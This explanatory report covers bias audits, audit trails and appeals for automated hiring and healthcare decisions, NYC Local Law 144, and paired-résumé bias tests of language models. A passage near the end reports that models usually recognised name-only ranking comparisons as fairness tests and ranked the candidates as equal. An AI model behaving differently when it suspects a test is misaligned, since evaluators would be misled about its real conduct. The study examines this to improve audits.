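# Independent validation, audit trails and human appeal for automated decisions in hiring and healthcare

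## What validation, audit trails and appeals are meant to do

An automated decision is one about a person that software makes, or that a human makes largely on the basis of software's output. Employers use software to score, rank and reject job applicants. Hospitals use it to identify patients who may be getting sicker, and insurers use it to estimate how much care a patient will need and so how much care to pay for. Three safeguards recur in laws and professional guidance on such decisions: someone other than the maker tests the tool, the organisation keeps records that let it reconstruct each decision, and the affected person can appeal to a human who reviews the decision and can change it.

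Two invented cases show what the safeguards have to deal with.

A freight company advertises a job for a dispatcher and receives 200 applications. It rents a résumé ranker from a software vendor that scores each résumé from 0 to 100, and the company's recruiter opens only those that score 70 or more. One applicant has six years of dispatching experience in the army, but she scores 58 because she listed it under "Service", a heading the ranker skips. The recruiter never opens her résumé, and two days later she gets a rejection email.

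A 79-year-old man breaks his hip, has surgery and moves to a nursing facility for rehabilitation, which his insurer covers. The insurer uses another company's tool, which compares him with past patients and predicts that he will go home on day 17. On day 15, the insurer sends notice that it will stop paying after day 17. His file says he has a wife at home who can help him, but she died in the spring, and he cannot yet climb the stairs to his flat.

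In both cases one company builds the tool, another uses it, and a third party is affected by the result. The ranker's vendor knows how the software computes a score, but it never meets the applicant and may not learn whether the people ranked highly did well in the job. The freight company sees the scores and, later, how its hires turn out. It cannot see how the software produced the score of 58, and it will never find out how the people it rejected would have done. The applicant has only the email. She may not know that software scored her, yet only she could point out the six missing years. The patient is a little better off because he has a dated written notice and a physiotherapist who watches him on the stairs every day, but he does not have the prediction or the facts used to make it.

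Sometimes the people using an automated tool understand its decisions no better than the people it affects. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that a system without safeguards can turn away qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination.

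### How widely organisations use such tools

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in a federal data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Use was much more common in hospitals that belong to a larger system (86%) than in independent ones (37%). Of the hospitals with predictive models, 80% got at least some from the company that sold them their records software. Most said they had evaluated models for accuracy (82%) and bias (74%), though only 57% had checked all or most of their models for bias. These figures are self-reported, and roughly half of the hospitals surveyed replied.

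Figures for hiring are lower and vary more with the question. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of these, 27% reported AI in recruiting and 39% reported it anywhere in human resources, rising to 60% in the largest organisations. Some of the recruiting tools only schedule interviews or place job ads, and make no decisions about candidates. In a Resume Genius poll of 1,000 hiring managers, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, nearly 80% said they use AI somewhere in hiring. Only 6% said AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. By the managers' account, then, a person is nearly always involved, so much depends on what that person does.

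### Three safeguards and the failures they should catch

In independent validation, someone other than a tool's maker tests whether it works as claimed. For the ranker, they test whether people with high scores do the job better than people with low ones. For the discharge tool, they test whether patients are ready to go home on about the predicted day. Local validation is the same kind of test on the people and records of the organisation that will use the tool. A bias audit measures whether a tool's outputs or errors differ between groups such as sexes or races. These tests look at many cases at once and should catch a tool that does not work or that treats groups differently.

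American employment regulations have set a standard for validating hiring tests since 1978, long before résumé rankers. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 2024) accept three kinds of evidence that a test is valid. An employer can show that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance, that the test's content represents important parts of the job, or that the test measures a trait that matters for success in the job. The evidence must also fit the way the employer uses the test, and data that justify a pass mark may be too weak to justify a ranking. The freight company might have good grounds for its cut-off at 70 but none for calling the applicant with 91 before the one with 84.

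An audit trail records the inputs, model version, output and human action behind a single decision so that someone can reconstruct it later. Without this record, even the people who made the decision may be unable to explain it.

Contestability is the affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, dispute it and have it changed. It should catch errors in individual cases, such as the missing army years or the wife who has died. Some laws, including the EU's data protection regulation, give people a right to human review, but that right is of little use to the applicant if she never learns that a ranker scored her. An appeal differs from a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve the software's output before it takes effect, because an appeal brings in someone with new facts and a reason to press them. The human in the loop usually sees only what the software and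 the file contain, and may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

The safeguards depend on one another. Suppose an independent tester confirms the discharge tool's prediction that half of all patients like this man go home by day 17. The other half need longer, and only someone who looks at his case can tell which half he belongs to, because the tool's data doesn't show it. If the applicant complains and the recruiter gives her an interview, her problem is solved, but every other veteran who used the heading "Service" has lost the same points. Most of them will never complain, so finding them takes a test across many résumés. Testers and reviewers both need records. A tester has to match past scores to what happened later, and a reviewer who cannot see what the ranker extracted from the résumé has only a score and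 the applicant's word to examine.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measure in a bias audit is the selection rate, the share of a group that the tool or the employer selects. Suppose the freight company's 200 applicants are 100 men and 100 women, and 40 men and 30 women score 70 or more. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the ratio for women is 30% / 40% = 0.75.

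Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact, more commonly called disparate impact, occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The employer can still defend the practice by showing that the test is valid for the job, so a poor ratio starts an investigation but does not decide its outcome. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability.

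The rule is rough, and the EEOC text qualifies it in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. With 100 people in each group, for example, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more, like the one behind the freight company's 0.75, about one time in seven. With 1,000 in each group, the same rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A ratio above 0.8 can count as adverse impact when the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. If a large employer selects 45% of 10,000 men and 40% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.89, but a gap of that size almost never arises by chance. If an employer keeps no figures and employs unusually few people from a group, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

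The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how this framework applies to AI. Federal policy has since turned against the framework. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violate the Constitution because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. That opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still be liable, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC has also sent a proposal to rescind its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Even so, experts interviewed for Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*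 (2026) advise employers to keep measuring adverse impact and validating their tests. The impact ratio is also used outside federal guidance, most directly in New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools.

### Measures of error

Selection rates show who gets through, but not whether the tool was right about them. For example, a hospital tool that warns of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, might flag 120 of 1,000 patients. Of the 50 patients who will develop the injury, it flags 40.

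Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 40 of 120, or 33%. Positive predictive value can fall even when sensitivity stays the same. In a second hospital, where only 10 patients in 1,000 will develop the injury, the same tool with the same sensitivity and rate of false alarms would flag about 91 people, of whom 8 would be true cases. Its positive predictive value would fall to about 9% with no change to the software. This is one good reason for local validation. According to a study based on a 2023 hospital survey and reported by MedTech Dive, more hospitals need to check models on their own data.

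Sensitivity and positive predictive value both depend on where the hospital sets its threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the tool scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the tool ranks every true case above every non-case. If two true cases score 80 and 50, and three non-cases score 60, 40 and 20, they form six pairs of a true case and a non-case. The true case has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5 / 6, or 0.83.

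AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. It can therefore be high even when the scores themselves are far off. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. A tool that gives 100 patients a 20% risk is well calibrated if about 20 of them have the outcome. If only 10 do, the tool overstates the risk twofold.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

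When groups' underlying rates differ, a tool generally cannot select the groups at equal rates, make errors at equal rates in each, and be equally well calibrated for each, all at the same time. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified and 20 of 100 in group B, and the tool passes 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in both. The error rates are equal, but the tool passes 45 people from A and 24 from B, an impact ratio of 0.53. Of those who pass, 89% are qualified in A and 67% in B, so a pass is weaker evidence of being qualified in B. If the employer equalised the selection rates by passing 21 more people from B, at most four of them could be qualified and at least 17 would be unqualified, so the error rates would no longer match.

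*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a general version for tools that give probabilities. Let p be the share of true cases in a group, y the average score of its true cases and x the average score of its non-cases. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p) as long as y is below 1. If x and y are the same in two groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every non-case scores 0 and every true case scores 1.

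An auditor who calls a tool fair therefore has to say by which measure, and the choice of measure depends on which mistake does more harm. The source of the underlying rates also matters. If past managers undervalued people in group B, the managers' records will undercount the qualified people in that group.

### What an audit trail has to hold

For a single decision, the record should contain the items below, filled in here for the two invented cases.

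| Item | The applicant | The patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs as they stood | The résumé, and what the ranker extracted from it: "dispatching experience: 0 years" | Age, fracture, date of surgery, "wife at home" |
| Model version | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Threshold or rule | Recruiter opens scores of 70 or more | Payment stops on the predicted day |
| Output | 58 | Home on day 17 |
| Who saw it | Nobody | A case manager, on day 14 |
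| What they did | Nothing; the rejection email went out automatically | Sent the notice |
| Why | No reason on file | "Predicted date reached" |

"As they stood" matters because files change. If a nurse corrects the patient's record on day 16, anyone who opens it a month later will find a widower who lives alone and won't understand why the insurer expected him home so soon. The model version matters because models change too. If the vendor releases version 4.3 with a better résumé reader, the freight company could run the applicant's résumé again, get a 77 and conclude that she was mistaken about having failed. The record should also include the threshold, because a recruiter may raise it for one vacancy and lower it for the next, and without it no one can tell whether a score of 58 was a pass.

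The last three rows cover the human side of the decision. An organisation can easily leave these records out because the software does not produce them. Without them, nobody can tell whether a case manager read the physiotherapist's notes and disagreed, or never opened the notes.

Records that are sufficient for a bias audit may not be sufficient for individual appeals. The Uniform Guidelines require employers to keep information on how their selection procedures affect each group, but allow them to keep it for only a sample when there are many applicants. A sample is enough to calculate an impact ratio but does not help applicants outside it, so an organisation that wants to hear individual appeals has to keep the full record for everyone, including the people it rejected without opening their files.

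## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 of 2021 in November 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences between sexes and races, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use it.

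The law's text leaves most of the audit method open. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued after two rounds of public comment, provides the details. Neither the law nor the rule sets a passing mark. According to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer does not have to take any particular action if an audit suggests disparate impact, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

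### Which tools count

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a score, classification or recommendation about a candidate. It applies only if the employer uses the software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rule, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other evidence. A computer must also have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights, so the law does not cover a checklist whose points a manager assigned by hand.

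The law would apply to the freight company from the invented case if it were hiring for a New York office. Its recruiter uses the score alone to decide which résumés to open, and the law covers screening as well as the final choice. If the recruiter instead read all 200 résumés and gave the score the same weight as two other criteria, the company could use the same ranker without an audit. Applicants cannot see how the recruiter uses the score, and the employer initially judges whether the law applies.

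Many employers decide that the law does not cover their hiring tool. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that Ben Fichter, whose firm ConductorAI audits hiring tools, told the Wall Street Journal that employers often argue that their tool doesn't entirely replace human decision-making. That argument can fail, because the law also covers a tool that leaves the decision to a person if the tool's score outweighs every other factor.

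### Who may audit, and with what data

An auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The department doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. The employer must make sure an audit takes place, but a vendor can commission one and share it with its customers. The auditor's client is therefore usually a company with a stake in the result.

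The audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates. If there is too little for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data, which the rule defines as any data that is not historical. The employer must explain where the test data came from, but the department has set no standard for its quality or threshold for statistical significance. The department does not let auditors use software to guess people's race or sex, so candidates who decline to state them go into an "unknown" category.

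Several employers that use the same tool may pool their data for one audit, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer that contributed its own data or has never used the tool before can rely on the pooled audit.

### What the auditor calculates

If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. In an example from the department's rule, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.98. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

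In that example, only the ratio for Native American women, 0.79, is below the four-fifths line of 0.8. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but must still publish the number of applicants, their selection rate and a reason for the omission. Leaving out the ratio avoids drawing conclusions from very few people, but it also means that the smallest groups can go years without a published ratio.

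Many tools give scores and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The median can be a poor substitute for the employer's real cut-off. At the freight company, 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women scored 70 or more, a ratio of 0.75. Suppose another 10 men and 20 women scored above the median but below 70. The audited ratio would then be 1.00, because 50 men and 50 women scored above the median, but the recruiter would still open the résumés of 40 men and 30 women.

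Before enforcement began, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that neither the rule's median-based measure nor the comparison of average scores in an earlier draft captures differences between groups across the whole range of scores. In their theoretical examples, both measures seemed to underestimate bias. The researchers worked at Holistic AI, a London company that later became one of the most common auditors under the law.

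### How pooled data can hide a problem

Suppose two employers use the same tool and pool their results for one audit. Employer A selects men at twice the rate of women, while Employer B selects half of the men and half of the women.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer A | 10 of 100 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 100 of 200 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 1.00 |
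| Pooled | 110 of 300 (36.7%) | 155 of 400 (38.8%) | 1.06 |

The disparity disappears in the pooled figures, where women do slightly better than men, because three-quarters of the women but only two-thirds of the men applied to employer B, where everyone had a good chance. Employer A contributed its data, so it can post the pooled audit on its website and meet the law's requirements.

Pooling employers' data can also create a disparity that no single employer has. For example, if one employer selects 10% of its 100 male applicants and 10% of its 300 female applicants, and another selects 50% of 300 men and 50% of 100 women, their pooled selection rates are 40% for men and 20% for women, a ratio of 0.5. An auditor can avoid both mistakes by reporting each employer's figures separately, but the rule doesn't require it.

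### What employers publish and what candidates learn

Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary of the tool's latest audit, or a link to one, in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in the unknown category, and the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for the other categories. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all of this information up for at least six months after it last uses the tool. It does not have to send the audit to the city.

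Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. It can be a general statement on the employer's website, so an employer that posted one in January can use the tool in June on someone who applied that morning.

The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. The law firm DLA Piper describes this as a right to "opt out" in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), but the department's rule explicitly does not require employers to provide an alternative process. An employer can refuse a request unless another law, such as a disability law, requires an accommodation. Candidates can also find out what type of data the tool collects, where the data comes from and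 how long the employer keeps it. Local Law 144 gives them no right to see their own score, learn why they were rejected or have a person reconsider the decision.

An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. The Rules of the City of New York set the standard amounts at $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 after that. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give notice. *Local Law 144* does not affect candidates' existing rights to sue, and complaints about discrimination itself go to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

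### Why a missing audit proves nothing

To see what job seekers could find out, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job postings of 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

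The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but this doesn't show that all of those employers were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may use one but have decided that the law does not cover it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it is hiding or that it posted somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is lawful or a violation. When they and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

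The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8 in the 13 reports that remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Employers had left out another 20% of the ratios under the 2% rule, most of them for Indigenous groups. Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them, because a low ratio on a public website could help a plaintiff or a federal investigator, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines.

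There is some evidence that this happened. In interviews for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors described clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

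### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, covered a larger collection of audits, with less favorable results. The researchers gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

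That figure is a share of audits, whereas the nine low ratios out of 386 are individual ratios from a different sample. A full audit has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations), and one low ratio is enough to put the audit among the 53%. With so many small groups, some low ratios will arise by chance. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some candidates' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits these candidates far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range this leaves for a group's true selection rate. If a tool selected s of the group's n known applicants, and the race or sex of x more applicants is unknown, the rate could be anywhere from s / (n + x) to (s + x) / (n + x). Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group,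 with the tool rejecting them all at the low end and selecting them all at the high end.

The city's own example has 250 unknown applicants. The tool selected 170 of the 390 known Black applicants. If all the unknown applicants were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could range from 27% (170 / 640), if none of the unknowns were selected, to 66% (420 / 640), if all were. Dividing by the 52% rate for white applicants gives a range of 0.51 to 1.27 around the published ratio of 0.84. Across the real audits that disclosed the number of unknowns, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. The researchers acknowledge that its assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, that share was 28%.

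Test data appeared in 16% of the reports. One auditor used a random number generator to produce scores for fake applicants, and another audit used data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Results like these may have nothing to do with how the tool treats real people.

Pooling made even the audits of real applicants hard to interpret, because readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue contained identical figures that probably came from the same analyses. Most audits also left out the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. Without that date or a version number, Gerchick and colleagues had trouble telling whether results changed between 2023 and 2024 because the software had changed.

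Even a flawless audit would not cover age, disability or pregnancy. Age is the main issue in a lawsuit over the software company Workday's screening tools. The audit also would not show whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose people by coin toss would have impact ratios close to 1 in every large group, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants.

### Auditors' access and independence

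The law puts its duties on employers, but the vendor usually holds the model and its training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also leave open whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process, including the recruiter. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had serious trouble getting the data they needed, and the published audits rarely stated how much access the auditor had.

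The law requires little more than calculating ratios from a spreadsheet, which an auditor can do with little access. Some auditors do more. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by auditors who have published reports under the law, adds checks of how the company governs the tool and assesses its risks, on the grounds that figures alone don't capture the effects of bias. But an employer that wants only the legal minimum can hire a different auditor. Gerchick and colleagues suggest licensing or accreditation for auditors, and measures to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable opinion.

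### The case for the law

Before 2023 the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. The critics' evidence comes largely from audits that Local Law 144 made public, which Gerchick and colleagues have compiled into a public dataset. The law also created a market for algorithm auditors, who can now compare methods and point out what doesn't work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) did so in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, after their firm, Eticas, built software for these audits. They offer their findings to help other cities and states write similar laws.

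Wright and colleagues think the law may also have effects inside companies. An employer that has to commission an audit must first find out which tools it has and what its recruiters do with the scores, and it may decide it doesn't need some of them. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That would reduce bias from software, though nobody knows whether the people who took over were any fairer. The department's *AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry* also advises employers to keep records of every electronic hiring tool, how the company used it, what other methods it used and what notices it gave. Those records would be a useful part of an audit trail, but they wouldn't document each decision.

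Both research teams would keep compulsory audits but change the design. They want employers to file their audits in a central public archive and have less freedom to decide that the law does not apply to them. Wright and colleagues would define the tools by their output, such as a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight an employer claims to give it. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one.

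### Enforcement and the Comptroller's audit

The department has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In its FAQ, it asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which a rejected applicant usually cannot know unless the employer has given notice. So the employers that hide their tools most completely are the least likely to be the subject of a usable complaint.

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's phone line for information and complaints, and that 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,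 NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It took the 32 names from the work of Cornell researchers and the ACLU, and all of the companies had published something, so the review could not identify employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

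In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited its limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of audits and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff found.

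The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's priorities. In October 2026 The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described the administration's strategy as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies.

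The audit rules have changed less than the department has. In August 2026 its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, gave instructions for reporting a missing audit, summary or notice, and listed no amendment to the 2023 rule. The council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect city employees, including how the city hires them, but does not amend Local Law 144. The department's larger budget gives it less justification for waiting until someone complains.

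## Testing language models that screen résumés

New York's impact ratios compare real applicants, so a low ratio can come from the tool or from differences in the applicants' experience. A paired-résumé test separates the two by using applications that are identical except for names suggesting different races or sexes, so a consistent difference in the results must come from the names. Economists have tested human employers this way for more than twenty years by sending made-up applications to real vacancies. Researchers now use the method on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because employers and vendors have started using them to read résumés.

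### Counting the pairs in which only one candidate advances

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave this test to fourteen models. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

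Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer don't affect the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-coded candidate advanced in 953 pairs, and only the Black-coded candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names.

If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs would divide about evenly. They divided 953 to 443, and McNemar's test measures how far that is from an even split: (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 6.6 only 1% of the time.

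Gao and colleagues modelled their test on a field experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. They estimate the gap among those human employers at 1.6 points, after adjusting for employer and occupation. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1 points for the same experiment, which is almost exactly the model's figure.

### The gap reverses after 2023

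GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White-coded names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results no longer count as significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. Gao and colleagues also compared men with women on thirteen of the models, using 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten later models favoured women, and two showed no clear gap. Here are seven of the models:

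| Model | Released | Only the White-coded name advanced | Only the Black-coded name advanced | Race gap in points | Sex gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for White | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | 0.61 for Black | 1.85 for women |
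| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black | 0.84 for women |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | No clear gap | 0.68 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | 1.60 for Black | 0.67 for women |

An audit that reports only impact ratios, like New York's, would show little wrong with most of these models. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 92% of White-coded candidates and 90% of Black-coded ones, a ratio of 0.98. Only Claude 3 Haiku's ratio for gender falls below the four-fifths threshold. It advanced about 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 0.79.

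Names can affect a model's answers even when the gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, about 12% of the total and twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. The differences went in each direction almost equally often, so they cancelled out in the average but still affected individual candidates.

Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected for bias in the text the models had learned from, and then moved the models towards neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and their study included only one model from 2023. Model size may also affect the race gap. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-coded names, but a much larger Llama model released four months later had no clear gap.

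The test was also much simpler than real screening. The models answered in one word, and the researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 models. The prompt gave the employer, job title, location and date, but not the duties. Several of the models were small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5.4-mini. Names were the only sign of race, though they can also suggest a person's income or education.

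### Why an earlier test found the opposite

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a 2024 University of Washington test of three embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and software compares two lists to measure how similar the texts are. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions, and counted the most similar 10% for each job as selected. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. No test favoured Black men over white men.

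The 85.1% is a share of statistical tests, each covering one model and one occupation. It doesn't mean a White applicant had an 85% chance of beating a Black one, and it can't be compared with a gap of 2.12 points.

The design could explain much of the disagreement. Wilson and Caliskan selected only a tenth of the résumés, so a tiny change in similarity could exclude one, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates. They also chose White names that were about five and a half times as common in written text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population, so some of the effect may come from how rare a name is. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that select résumés by similarity can be as sensitive to changes unrelated to race or sex as to changes that signal them.

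The models' age may also matter, since all three embedding models build on Mistral 7B, a language model from 2023. Training a chatbot to give fair answers may do little to make a model that only measures similarity fairer.

### Newer models and more realistic prompts

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated candidates from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. The study planned 36 comparisons between groups across hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and none was statistically significant after correction. In the yes-or-no hiring task, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points and could have been due to chance. The researchers used only twelve basic profiles in each field, with short prompts and reasoning switched off where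 possible.

In the rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race or sex, as signalled by candidates' names, although the data are also consistent with the two effects being equal.

The models also usually identified a test in which four candidates differed only in their names. They always ranked the four as equal, and when the researchers asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test. Candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood also tied every time, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But such an obvious test can't show how a model would rank candidates of different quality. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on groups of candidates with different qualifications, which the models rarely described as a test.

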